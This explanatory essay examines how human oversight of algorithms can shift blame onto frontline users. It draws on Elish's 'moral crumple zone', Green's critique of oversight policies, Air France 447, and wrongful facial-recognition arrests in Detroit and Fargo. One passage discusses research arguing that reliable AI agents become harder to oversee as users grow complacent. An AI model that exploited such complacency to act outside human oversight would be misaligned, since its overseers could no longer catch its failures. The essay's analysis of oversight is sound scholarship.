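# Human oversight of algorithms and the blame placed on frontline users

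## What human oversight is, and the claim that it shifts blame

Human oversight of an algorithm means that a person reviews its output when a particular decision is made and has the formal power to reject that output. Police forces, insurers, benefit offices and software companies rely on it as a safeguard, and many laws and official guidelines require it. Critics argue that the safeguard often fails, and that the reviewer then takes the blame for a system that other people chose and built. Two scholars have done most to develop this argument. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016), Madeleine Clare Elish gave a name to the person who takes the blame. Ben Green (2021, revised 2022) surveyed the policies that put people in that position.

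In a hypothetical housing benefit office, a clerk receives 200 recommendations a day from an algorithm, each to continue or stop a household's payments, and approves or rejects them one by one. The clerk approves a recommendation to stop paying a family that is fully entitled to the money, and the family loses its home. An internal inquiry finds a payslip in the file that contradicted the recommendation. The office disciplines the clerk because the clerk had the power to reject it.

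The clerk is the *frontline user*, meaning the employee or contractor who acts on the algorithm's output. The director who decided to adopt the algorithm and the managers who set the quota of 200 are the *leaders*. The company that built and sold the algorithm is the *vendor*. If the clerk had gone against the recommendation, that would have been an *override*.

If the algorithm is wrong once in every hundred cases, the clerk meets two bad recommendations a day and, in an eight-hour day without breaks, has less than two and a half minutes for each file. A clerk who catches nine bad recommendations out of ten, which would be very good, still misses one every five working days, or about 45 a year. Leaders who knew the error rate and the quota could have worked this out in advance, but the clerk could not unless somebody had passed on the error rate. The inquiry looked at only one file from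 one afternoon, which made a predictable result of the set-up look like a lapse of attention.

People use the word "responsible" for at least four things in a case like this, and much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings. A person *causes* a harm if it would not have happened had they acted differently. The family would have kept its home if the clerk had rejected the recommendation, but also if the director had not bought the algorithm or the vendor had built a better one, so all of them are among the causes. *Moral responsibility* also depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on whether they had a real chance to act differently. *Legal liability* is what a court can make someone pay or suffer for, and it can exist without moral fault. An employer may owe the family compensation for the clerk's mistake even if every manager behaved well. *Accountability*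 means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. In the invented office, only the clerk had to do that, though the clerk's moral responsibility is at least debatable.

### Three older ideas behind the claim

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems that the system misses. The research that Green reviews divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite visible evidence against it, as the clerk did with the payslip. In an error of omission, a person does nothing about a problem because the system raised no alarm. Careful staff are also at risk, because long experience of a system being right teaches people to rely on it, and relying on it usually works. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that a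 highly reliable AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks for a user, can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent and its rare failures are harder to notice.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a process because they expect a machine to do it more reliably than a person. They cannot automate all of it, so they leave the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both jobs can be harder than the original one. If the machine is used because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no obvious way to tell whether a given decision is right. Green, quoting Bainbridge, calls this monitoring an "impossible task". Taking over is also hard because an operator who no longer does the work by hand, such as a clerk who only approves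 recommendations, slowly loses the skill to do it, and must then step in under abnormal conditions, when the work is hardest.

The *problem of many hands* concerns everyone else who contributes to a computer system. There are so many of them that it is hard to find anyone whose share is large enough to blame. In a 1996 article that Elish draws on, Helen Nissenbaum listed this as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, along with software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. In the benefit office, one agency collected the data, the vendor's engineers trained the model on it, a procurement officer accepted the test results and a manager set the quota. Each of them can truthfully say that someone else could have caught the error later, but the clerk cannot, because the clerk came last and the approval is in the clerk's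 name.

### Elish's moral crumple zone and Air France 447

Nissenbaum explains why a gap in accountability opens, and Elish examines who gets blamed as a result. Elish (2019) defines a moral crumple zone as a case in which people misattribute responsibility for an action to someone "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system". The metaphor comes from car design, where the front of a car crumples in a crash so that the driver does not take the full force. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, while the human operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for the failure. Elish adds that this can happen by accident or by intention.

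Her fullest example from aviation is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, a "fly-by-wire" design in which the pilot's stick sends signals to a computer that moves the control surfaces. In the ordinary mode, normal law, the computer overrides any input that would take the aircraft outside the conditions in which it can fly. When the computer lacks the data it needs, it switches to alternate law, in which the pilots have more direct control but lose many of those protections.

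According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigators, the Air France 447 accident sequence began when ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the sensors from which the aircraft derives its airspeed, and the speed readings stopped agreeing with one another. The autopilot disconnected and the controls went into alternate law, as the designers intended when the automation lacked reliable data. From that moment, two copilots were flying the aircraft by hand, at night, in a storm. The captain had left the cockpit before the sequence began, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The aircraft went from cruising flight at 35,000 feet to the water in about four and a half minutes, as AeroSafety World (2012) reported.

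Elish acknowledges that the pilots then responded wrongly. One of them pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose. A recorded voice announced a stall, the condition in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Every pilot learns to lower the nose in a stall, but he kept pulling back. The angle between wing and airflow should have been about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at around 10; it reached 23 and later 41. Elish writes that at the start the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover.

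But the design of the aircraft made recovery harder. The control sticks didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. At 41 degrees, the angle was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct move, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The younger two pilots also had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, much as Bainbridge's second irony describes, because they had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft of this type, where the work is largely monitoring.

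The investigators' report named a combination of causes, including the probes, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's responses and training. In Elish's reading, American news coverage turned this into a story about pilots. She quotes a CNN article in which the autopilot disconnected, the pilots "did not know how to react" and the crew lost "cognitive control of the situation". The article did not mention until its second half that Airbus already knew of icing failures in the A330's Pitot probes and had begun to replace them, and that this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish compares this coverage with a 1986 newspaper article about an earlier fly-by-wire Airbus, the A320, in which an aviation expert promised that the aircraft would protect everyone aboard from "any dumb moves by the pilot". *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook*, her 2016 Slate essay, argues that people regard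 automation as safer than humans until something goes wrong, and then expect the human to be the safer part.

Rules reinforce the habit. US federal regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and according to Elish the courts have consistently upheld this, however little of the flight the pilot controls by hand. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it leaves the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on flight 447 never malfunctioned. If every technical component met its specification, only the person can have failed. This is why Elish insists that she means more than scapegoating. Scapegoating requires an accuser who wants someone to blame, whereas here the definition of a working autopilot assigns the failure to the pilot before anyone makes an accusation.

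Her evidence has limits. She presents the CNN story as typical but doesn't count how the coverage as a whole divided the blame, and she says she is writing about American perceptions of fault, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician had entered commands in a rapid, faulty sequence, and the screen wrongly indicated that the machine had delivered no dose. The technicians might have taken the blame, but the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. She suggests that moral crumple zones form in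 the days after a sudden and highly publicised accident.

The later history of flight 447 supports her claim about timing but complicates the rest. Air France and Airbus consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. In 2023 a Paris court found that the companies had made mistakes, but acquitted them of manslaughter because nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026) notes that the judgment still acknowledged their civil liability. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies, finding them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). The court faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and failing to inform airlines' crews properly, and Air France for failing to train and inform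 its pilots. It did not rule out that the pilots had made errors, but it held that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them".

So the best-known moral crumple zone in aviation did not last, at least in law, though it took nearly seventeen years to undo. The judgment is not final. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to France's highest court and pointed out that the ruling contradicts the conclusions investigating judges reached in 2019. The case also shows why it matters to distinguish the four senses of "responsible". The pilots' inputs were a cause of the crash on every account, including the appeal court's, but this did not settle whether the pilots deserved the blame.

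### Green's argument about oversight policies

Elish studied accidents, while Green asks what happens when governments deliberately make human operators the main protection against a harmful algorithm. He collected 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by what they require. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the best-known of these is the European Union's data protection regulation. Fourteen allow the algorithm but stress that an official keeps discretion. Seven go further and require the human input to be "meaningful", which generally means the person must understand the system and have real authority to depart from it.

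A rule against solely automated decisions lets an agency add a person who approves whatever arrives. A rule about discretion gives officials the right to disagree with the algorithm but doesn't make them better at knowing when to. Requiring meaningful input is meant to fix both problems, but it assumes that training, explanations and authority are enough to make people good at the task. The first flaw Green identifies, that people cannot do the checking these policies require, applies to all three kinds of policy. He bases this claim on experiments and field studies of people working with algorithms, and the first half of his case depends on that evidence. In a Slate op-ed he co-wrote, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, he warned against treating "even 'meaningful' human involvement" as a cure.

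The second flaw follows from the first. If human oversight does not work but everyone acts as though it does, requiring it makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can defend an error-prone algorithm by pointing to the caseworker who oversees it, even if it could not have defended the algorithm alone. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the same worry from psychology, asking whether mandated oversight adds anything or merely persuades people to trust AI. Green argues that this false security also benefits agency leaders and vendors. When the algorithm does harm, they can point to the person who had the final say, which shifts accountability from those who chose and built the system to the frontline user. One of his examples is Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match.

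Green thinks better checking would not solve both problems. Even if caseworkers caught every wrong output, the oversight requirement would still focus attention on the single decision and the person who makes it. Leaders and vendors make the earlier choices, such as whether to sort people by prediction at all, what to predict and how much error to tolerate. A caseworker who can reject an output still can't change those choices. Perfect checking would prevent the harm, and therefore the blame, that comes from plain errors like the stopped payments in the benefit office. But it would not prevent harm that comes from the system's purpose. If leaders adopt an algorithm to cut support for the people least likely to find work, accurate predictions do the damage, and even the most careful reviewer will find no error to correct.

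Green's sharpest criticism is that institutions "have it both ways" by promoting an algorithm to the public as accurate and citing the human check when they defend it. His example is the Austrian public employment service, which developed an algorithm to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. By Green's account, the service promoted the predictions as accurate but answered criticism by saying that its caseworkers had the final say. It is odd to rely on caseworkers to correct an algorithm if it judges better than they do, and if they reliably correct it, its accuracy was a poor reason for adopting it.

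A caseworker may have information that the algorithm lacks, for instance that a jobseeker has just recovered from an illness, so the two together might do better than either alone. An agency could test whether they do before adopting the system. Green objects that agencies simply assume it. His alternative, institutional oversight, would require them to produce the evidence first and win public approval for it.

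Vendors of newer systems make a similar pair of promises. Passi and Singh look at OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an "agent mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it could handle complex tasks "from start to finish", but also acknowledged new risks and assured users, "you're always in control". The company was selling the product on how little users would have to do while relying on them to keep it safe. Passi and Singh conclude that users may become moral crumple zones for agents too, and they would divide the duty of oversight between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them.

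### Four questions to put to a case

The general claim that human oversight shifts blame is hard to test, because almost any harm has someone close to it who did something imperfectly. The claim is easier to test when it is broken into four questions about a particular case.

One question is who chose the system and set the terms of its use, such as quotas, staffing and training. Frontline users rarely have a say in either. The pilots of flight 447 did not choose the probes on their aircraft or the content of their training.

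People cannot sensibly decide when to distrust a system unless they know how often it fails and in what circumstances. After the crash of flight 447, an AP investigation found that Airbus, the plane's manufacturer, had known of problems with this type of Pitot tube since at least 2002, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

*Who could have stopped the harm?* A person needs more than the formal power to reject an output, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. According to Passi and Singh, the person also needs adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient sight of what it is doing, real control over it, and the chance to step in while that still helps. Several people may meet these conditions at different times, as the copilots had about four minutes to act while Airbus and Air France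 had years.

*Who was penalized?* A penalty can be dismissal, prosecution, a fine, compensation or public disgrace, and a company can be penalized without any of its leaders being penalized. The French appeal court fined Airbus and Air France 225,000 euros each, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for either company. Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died on the flight, told AP that he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, but the case was against the companies, not individuals.

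The claim holds when the answers to the first two questions point to leaders or the vendor, and the frontline user had no realistic chance to stop the harm but was still penalized. It fails when the user knew the system's weaknesses, had the time and authority to act, and ignored a plain warning, because the user then deserves the blame. It also fails when leaders or the vendor answered for their own part within a reasonable time. In many real cases, the user will have been careless and leaders will have made carelessness likely. For those cases, it is useful to compare each party's share of control with the size of its penalty.

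## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches in Detroit and Fargo

Green uses Detroit as an example of leaders shifting the blame for an algorithm onto the people who act on its output. In January 2020, police there arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had nothing to do with, after a facial recognition search wrongly matched him to the thief. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest of this kind, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him. Five years later, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, and her lawsuit is still before a court. In both cities, the police chief said that detectives had mishandled a lead. How much that explains the arrests depends on what the software gave the detectives and what anyone had told them about it.

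### How a search leads to an arrest

A search starts with a *probe photo* of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a faceprint, a digital code for its structure and details, and compares it with the faceprints of all the photos in a database, such as a state's driving licences or a police force's mugshots. It then ranks the closest candidates, usually with a score for each. Williams's lawyers explain in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that such systems give only likelihoods, so even the top candidate is not an identification.

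An examiner picks a candidate and passes the name to a detective as an *investigative lead*, which is a reason to investigate someone but not evidence against them. The detective may put the candidate's photo in a line-up with photos of other people, known as fillers, and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. If the witness picks the candidate, the detective can ask for an arrest warrant. A prosecutor and a judge review the request, and the judge should issue the warrant only if there is probable cause (roughly, a reasonable basis for believing the candidate committed the crime).

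Searching a large database can produce many false matches even when the software rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the database holds photos of 10 million people, and the software wrongly links two different people only once in every 100,000 comparisons. That would be a good error rate for unlocking a phone, where the software compares one face with one stored face. But a police search makes 10 million comparisons, so it will link the probe photo to about 100 innocent people. If the thief is in the database, he is one of about 101 candidates. If he isn't, every candidate is innocent, but the list will look much the same. The examiner may see only the top few names, but those are the people who, out of 10 million, look most like the person in the probe photo.

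Facial recognition also weakens the line-up, because an innocent person it selects may closely resemble the thief. Suppose police search for 100 thieves, and the top candidate is the thief in 50 cases and an innocent lookalike in the other 50. Police put each candidate in a line-up with five fillers. Eyewitnesses pick the thief 80% of the time and the lookalike 60% of the time, because the resemblance is so strong. They will then pick 40 thieves and 30 lookalikes, so the chance that a candidate is guilty rises only from 50% before the line-up to 57% once a witness has picked them.

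The result would be very different if the 50 innocent suspects had been identified through something unrelated to faces, such as a misread number plate. They would look no more like the thief than the fillers do, so even a witness who always picks somebody would choose them only about one time in six, or 8 times out of 50. A suspect the witness picked would then have an 83% chance of being guilty. The same line-up is much weaker evidence when a computer has already selected the suspect by his face.

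These numbers are all invented, and real error rates depend heavily on the photo and the person. Poor light, a turned head, low resolution or a hat removes details the software needs. The complaint also cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found the most false matches among West African, East African and East Asian people and the fewest among Eastern Europeans. False match rates could differ between countries by a factor of 100.

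### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

On 2 October 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's camera recorded him in poor light, and he wore a hat and never looked into the lens. Detroit police sent a still from the video to the Michigan State Police, who ran a facial recognition search. The software returned the photo from an expired driving licence belonging to Williams, but not the photo from his current one. Williams, a Black man, lived in a Detroit suburb with his wife and two daughters.

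Williams's complaint is the main source for what the detective did next, and Detroit later settled the case without admitting liability. According to the complaint, Detective Donald Bussa put Williams's current licence photo in a line-up with five others. He arranged for a security consultant for Shinola to view it, although she had not been in the shop on the day of the theft and had only watched the video. Police had told her that their lead came from facial recognition. While Bussa stood a few feet away, she compared the photos with a still from the video and picked Williams.

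This was hardly a line-up, because the consultant, unlike an eyewitness, had no memory of the thief to add to what the camera had captured. She repeated the software's comparison using the same poor footage, and she knew that a computer had produced the lead. Her choice could not independently support the match, although on paper it looked like a second piece of evidence.

Bussa then asked for a warrant. The complaint alleges that he mentioned the facial recognition "hit" but left out the poor quality of the probe photo, the expired licence, and that the person who picked Williams had never seen the thief. He also allegedly believed that the same thief had stolen from other shops, but didn't mention that police had a number plate from those thefts that had no connection to Williams. The prosecutors and magistrate were supposed to be further checks, but they could only judge what Bussa gave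 them. The prosecutors approved the request and the magistrate issued the warrant.

On 9 January 2020, officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his family. He spent about 30 hours in a crowded cell and slept on bare concrete. By his lawyers' account, when detectives finally showed him the picture of the thief, he told them it wasn't him, and one of them concluded that "the computer got it wrong". Mayor Mike Duggan said the detective on the case was off duty on the day of the arrest. When the detective came in and looked at the video, Duggan said, he immediately emailed the prosecutor because he thought they had the wrong man. If so, police could have found serious reason to doubt the match by watching the footage before the arrest.

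### What Detroit's leaders said

When the case became public in June 2020, Chief James Craig apologised for "shoddy" work by his investigators. He told BridgeDetroit, a local news site, that the arrest had "nothing to do with the technology" and "everything to do with poor investigative work". Duggan blamed "subpar detective work and subpar warrant prosecutor work". Neither of them thought the city's facial recognition system was flawed.

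Kelly (2020) reported in *‘Shoddy investigative work’* that Craig did acknowledge a lack of oversight in the case and said that under new policies staff would vet results and use them only as leads. He also said he was considering discipline for the investigators. The department opened an Internal Affairs investigation. *Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (Tarrant, 2024), a report on police practices that Williams's side commissioned, lists a notice of the investigation dated 1 July 2020. The ACLU's summary of the case does not mention anyone being disciplined.

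Craig's most quoted remark is harder to reconcile with his defence of the software. He said that if police used the technology "by itself" to identify someone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". Williams's lawyers quote this as an admission that the technology doesn't work, but Craig was more likely estimating how often police would name the wrong person if they ran a search and did nothing else. The 96 percent figure was not a measured error rate for the algorithm, and a search can also fail because the photo is bad or the thief isn't in the database.

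Even on this reading, the remark weakens the claim that technology had nothing to do with the arrest. If Craig was roughly right, 24 of every 25 names would be wrong, and each of those people would depend on a detective to notice the mistake. Good investigative work would matter a great deal, as he said, but so would the decision to let detectives work from such leads without special rules or training. According to Duggan, the search that produced Williams's name was in March 2019, and the city's Board of Police Commissioners did not draft a policy on facial recognition until that September.

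Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, took the opposite view. In a statement quoted in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement*, he said that relying on "shoddy technology merely creates shoddy investigations". Craig saw the detective's carelessness as separate from the technology, whereas Mayor thought the match itself caused it by convincing the detective that he had already found the culprit. This is automation bias, and Williams seems to have shared Mayor's view. "They thought this was some type of magic they were using," he told a reporter for Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

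In July 2019, about five months before Williams's arrest, Detroit police jailed Michael Oliver for more than two days over a snatched phone. The lead came from a facial recognition search on a distorted still from the victim's phone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Oliver's *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021) names the same detective, Bussa. The repetition could mean that Bussa was unusually careless, as Craig's explanation suggests, that nobody above him was checking how he used these leads, or both.

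Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest in 2023 is harder to blame on one detective. Craig had said publicly that the department had changed its policy so that an arrest like Williams's would never happen again. Detroit police then arrested Woodruff, who was pregnant, while she was getting her children ready for school. BridgeDetroit reported that James White, Craig's successor as chief, attributed the arrest to embarrassingly poor police work and not to facial recognition. In a later press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, he blamed "human error" and said that officers relied too heavily on the leads. But relying too heavily on a computer's output is a predictable human error, and a department can plan for it. The ACLU of Michigan argues in *Facial Recognition* that a line-up based on a facial recognition lead was behind every wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit. If that is right,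 the department's procedure was faulty, and blaming the officers involved would not fix it.

The same press report counted seven known wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches, three of them in Detroit. By September 2026, the count had risen to at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*, which drew on Fox News. These are minimum figures. An ACLU lawyer said in the same article that police sometimes deliberately leave AI out of their notes, so the arrested person may never learn of the search. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches. Detroit's large share may partly reflect heavy use of the technology or lawyers who were good at finding cases.

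Officials sometimes blame the software rather than a person. In Minnesota, police held 19-year-old Kylese Perryman for five days over a carjacking and robberies he had not committed. The ACLU said Hennepin County had attributed the mistake to facial recognition software rather than human error, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023). The county later said analysts had tried the software but found the images too unclear to use. A detective had also compared Perryman's booking photos with surveillance photos and declared a match. The ACLU accused the defendants of being "deliberately vague" about who or what had made the identification. Blaming the software may have been convenient because it spared both the detective and the analysts.

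### What the 2024 settlement changed

Williams sued the city, the chief in his official capacity, and Bussa personally. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to Ed White's Associated Press article *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The new rules are in an agreement attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The court can enforce them for four years, and the department may not weaken them during that time.

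Several rules address what went wrong in Williams's case. Police may now run a facial recognition search only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, so a theft of watches from a shop would not qualify. They can no longer arrest someone based only on a match followed by a line-up. Detectives need independent evidence before they hold the line-up, and only someone who saw the culprit in person may serve as the witness. The officer who shows the photos must not know which one shows the suspect, and must not tell the witness that police used facial recognition.

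The agreement also requires a second examiner and a supervisor to sign off on each lead, and two commanding officers to approve an arrest or a warrant request in writing. Detectives must attach the full report on the lead to any warrant request. The report must include the features of the probe photo that make the result less reliable, the date of the matching photo, and the number of other photos of the same person in the database. With that information, a prosecutor could have seen that the software had picked out an expired licence photo of Williams but not the current one.

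The department also had to audit all arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed a facial recognition lead. It must report weekly to the Board of Police Commissioners on how often police run facial recognition searches and for what crimes. These duties fall on leaders and partly overlap with Green's institutional oversight, but nobody first had to prove that the technology was worth using. Williams would have preferred the department to stop using it.

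The policy treats any violation as major misconduct, with dismissal as the stated remedy. This applies to supervisors who sign off on leads as well as detectives, so frontline users are not the only ones at risk. But the policy sets no comparable penalty for leaders who buy a poor system or fail to fund the training.

### Angela Lipps and the photo on the fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a licence for Clearview AI's facial recognition software. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, the complaint alleges that a West Fargo investigator searched for the face on one of the fake IDs and that the software returned a social media photo of Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse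 To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reported that West Fargo's police chief confirmed the software had found a "potential suspect with similar features" and that his department had passed the information to Fargo.

The Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, then compared the bank's surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and her licence photo. According to a local news story reposted by the forum user rainwall, he wrote in his charging document that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type, hairstyle and hair colour. On 2 June the police sent the case to the State's Attorney, the local prosecutor, who issued charges on 1 July. A judge signed a warrant and authorised Lipps's extradition from Tennessee.

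In March 2026, Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched for the face in the surveillance photos, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. The match came from the fake ID. That search could only suggest whose picture was on the card, and a fraudster can put anyone's picture on a fake card. If the card carried a photo of Lipps copied from social media, the arrest was wrong even though the software had matched the photo correctly.

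If the detective believed that the software had already matched Lipps to the woman in the bank, he would have taken his own look at the video as a second check, but it was the only time anyone compared the two. Some likeness was also to be expected, because the software had picked Lipps out for her resemblance to a photo the culprit had used as her own.

On 14 July, armed officers arrested Lipps while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and another 55 in North Dakota, where she could not pay the $100,000 bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Lipps says that by then she had lost her home, car and other belongings.

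It is unclear how much of her nearly six months in detention was due to Fargo. Gulf News notes that she was held in Tennessee partly over probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct. *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026), from Electric 94.9, a radio station in her part of Tennessee, likewise says she was transferred to North Dakota after Tennessee officials had dealt with the probation matter. Neither gives the number of days involved. The uncertainty applies only to the 108 days she was held in Tennessee, not to the 55 days she then spent in jail in Fargo's county.

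Fargo police also dispute how long they knew Lipps was in jail. According to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), a detective learned on 5 December that she was in custody. Zibolski said his department had not known before then. But the TV station Valley News Live obtained an email showing that six Fargo detectives had received notice of the arrest in July, according to Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*. By the police timeline, the detective and the prosecutor did not interview Lipps until 19 December. Four days later, they agreed that the evidence no longer clearly connected her to the fraud.

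Zibolski conceded that his investigators had made errors, but he also defended the arrest as "the criminal justice system at work", because a prosecutor had reviewed the case and a judge had found probable cause. This defense reflects the problem of many hands, since it treats each further approval as a reason to think that nobody had done wrong. But neither the prosecutor nor the judge had investigated Lipps independently. If the detective misunderstood which photo West Fargo had searched, they had no obvious way to find out.

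Zibolski apologised to the community but not to Lipps, saying that the investigation was still active (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Her lawyers say nobody has formally cleared her name. Zibolski had filed for retirement some weeks before the press conference and has since left the department, but no report so far has tied his departure to the case.

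### The lawsuit and the city's answer

Lipps sued the city and Heck on 15 September 2026 for $10 million, alleging an unlawful arrest, malicious prosecution and other violations of her rights. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that she wants Heck personally to pay punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. Her case against the city is a *Monell* claim, named after a 1978 Supreme Court decision. She must show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation, because a city is not liable merely for employing the person who committed it.

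In its answer, the city acknowledges that Fargo police had no formal written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training on it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, which relays a report by Valley News Live. Both admissions concern leaders' choices, but they don't establish that the missing policy caused the arrest, and the city denies that its supervision was inadequate.

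The city and Heck also deny the central allegations against the detective: that he presented Lipps as positively identified, hid that the match was only a lead, and stopped investigating once he had it. They claim good faith and qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. They also say any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties outside the city's control, and stress that other agencies ran the searches. Defendants routinely list every available defence at this stage, so the claim that Lipps was at fault may not reach trial. Electric 94.9 reported on 2 December 2026 that the city wanted the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent Lipps from bringing it again.

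The city has not defended itself in court by blaming the detective. Both are likely to win if Heck had probable cause, so their interests largely coincide. In Detroit too, the city's lawyers represented Bussa along with the city, although Craig had publicly called the investigation shoddy. A detective can be blamed in public and still have his employer's legal protection, which is a reason to look at reputations and legal penalties separately.

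### What the detectives could have done, and what they could not

The case against the detectives is strong. Bussa could have asked where Williams was during the theft, and would have learned that he was driving home from work outside Detroit. He could also have interviewed people who were in the shop and told the magistrate how he got the identification. None of this required knowledge of algorithms. Detroit police have said that general rules on identifying suspects and making arrests already applied at the time. Even without a policy on facial recognition, a detective should know that someone who wasn't in the shop is not an eyewitness.

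In Fargo, asking West Fargo which photo it had searched would have exposed the mistaken assumption. Heck could also have called Lipps or asked for her bank records, which later ended the case. Her suit alleges that he also overlooked visible differences, including a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage didn't have. The detectives had more time than the clerk with 200 files a day or the pilot with four minutes. Williams was arrested about ten months after the search that produced his name, and Lipps about six weeks after her case was referred to the prosecutor.

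The strongest evidence against Heck is the complaint's allegation that a West Fargo investigator had the same match and decided not to seek charges because nothing else supported it. If that is true, an ordinary officer with the same information could see that it wasn't enough. But according to the complaint, West Fargo also had a policy against relying exclusively on facial recognition results, while Fargo had no written policy. The comparison counts against both the detective and his leaders.

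Only leaders could have supplied the policy, the training and a supervisor's review. Bussa allegedly received no training as a detective before or after his promotion. Fargo fits Green's argument less well because its leaders never adopted the software. Police chief Zibolski said his department "would not have allowed" it. Yet West Fargo police say Fargo had made "numerous requests" to use their system, so Fargo's officers were relying on it. Fargo's leaders can't be blamed for choosing the system, but they were responsible for knowing how their detectives found suspects.

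The day after Zibolski's press conference, the Fargo Police Department issued its policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026). A supervisor must now approve each search request and review the case before it goes to a prosecutor. Officers should submit all the probe photos from an incident, which addresses the confusion over the fake ID, and they may no longer run searches through other police departments. Their training should cover automation bias. These rules required no new technology, so the department could have written them before Lipps's arrest.

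Vendors controlled the accuracy of the algorithm and what it displayed when the probe photo was poor. Detroit and the Michigan State Police both used DataWorks, which supplies a program that runs other companies' algorithms. The complaint says that tests found higher false match rates for Black people in algorithms from Rank One, one of the two suppliers DataWorks recommended. A detective cannot correct a racial difference in error rates by investigating leads more carefully.

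Green's reading of Detroit is about half right. The chiefs did blame individual officers for failures of policy and supervision, and the vendor largely escaped attention. But the detective was partly to blame, because he had time, authority and simple ways to find the truth.

### Whether "lead only" is a safeguard

Vendors such as Clearview warn that their results are only leads. Lipps's complaint notes that vendors tell police in these disclaimers to corroborate a match with other evidence. An officer who follows this advice will avoid most wrongful arrests, and the West Fargo investigator may be one who did.

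The same warning appears on good and bad matches, so it can't help a detective decide which ones to distrust. Detroit's new report forms also carry a general warning, that a result "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT". But the examiner must also list what is wrong with the particular photo, and the forms have space for two commanders to approve or deny the next step. A warning is more likely to work as a safeguard when it contains information about the case and someone has to act on it.

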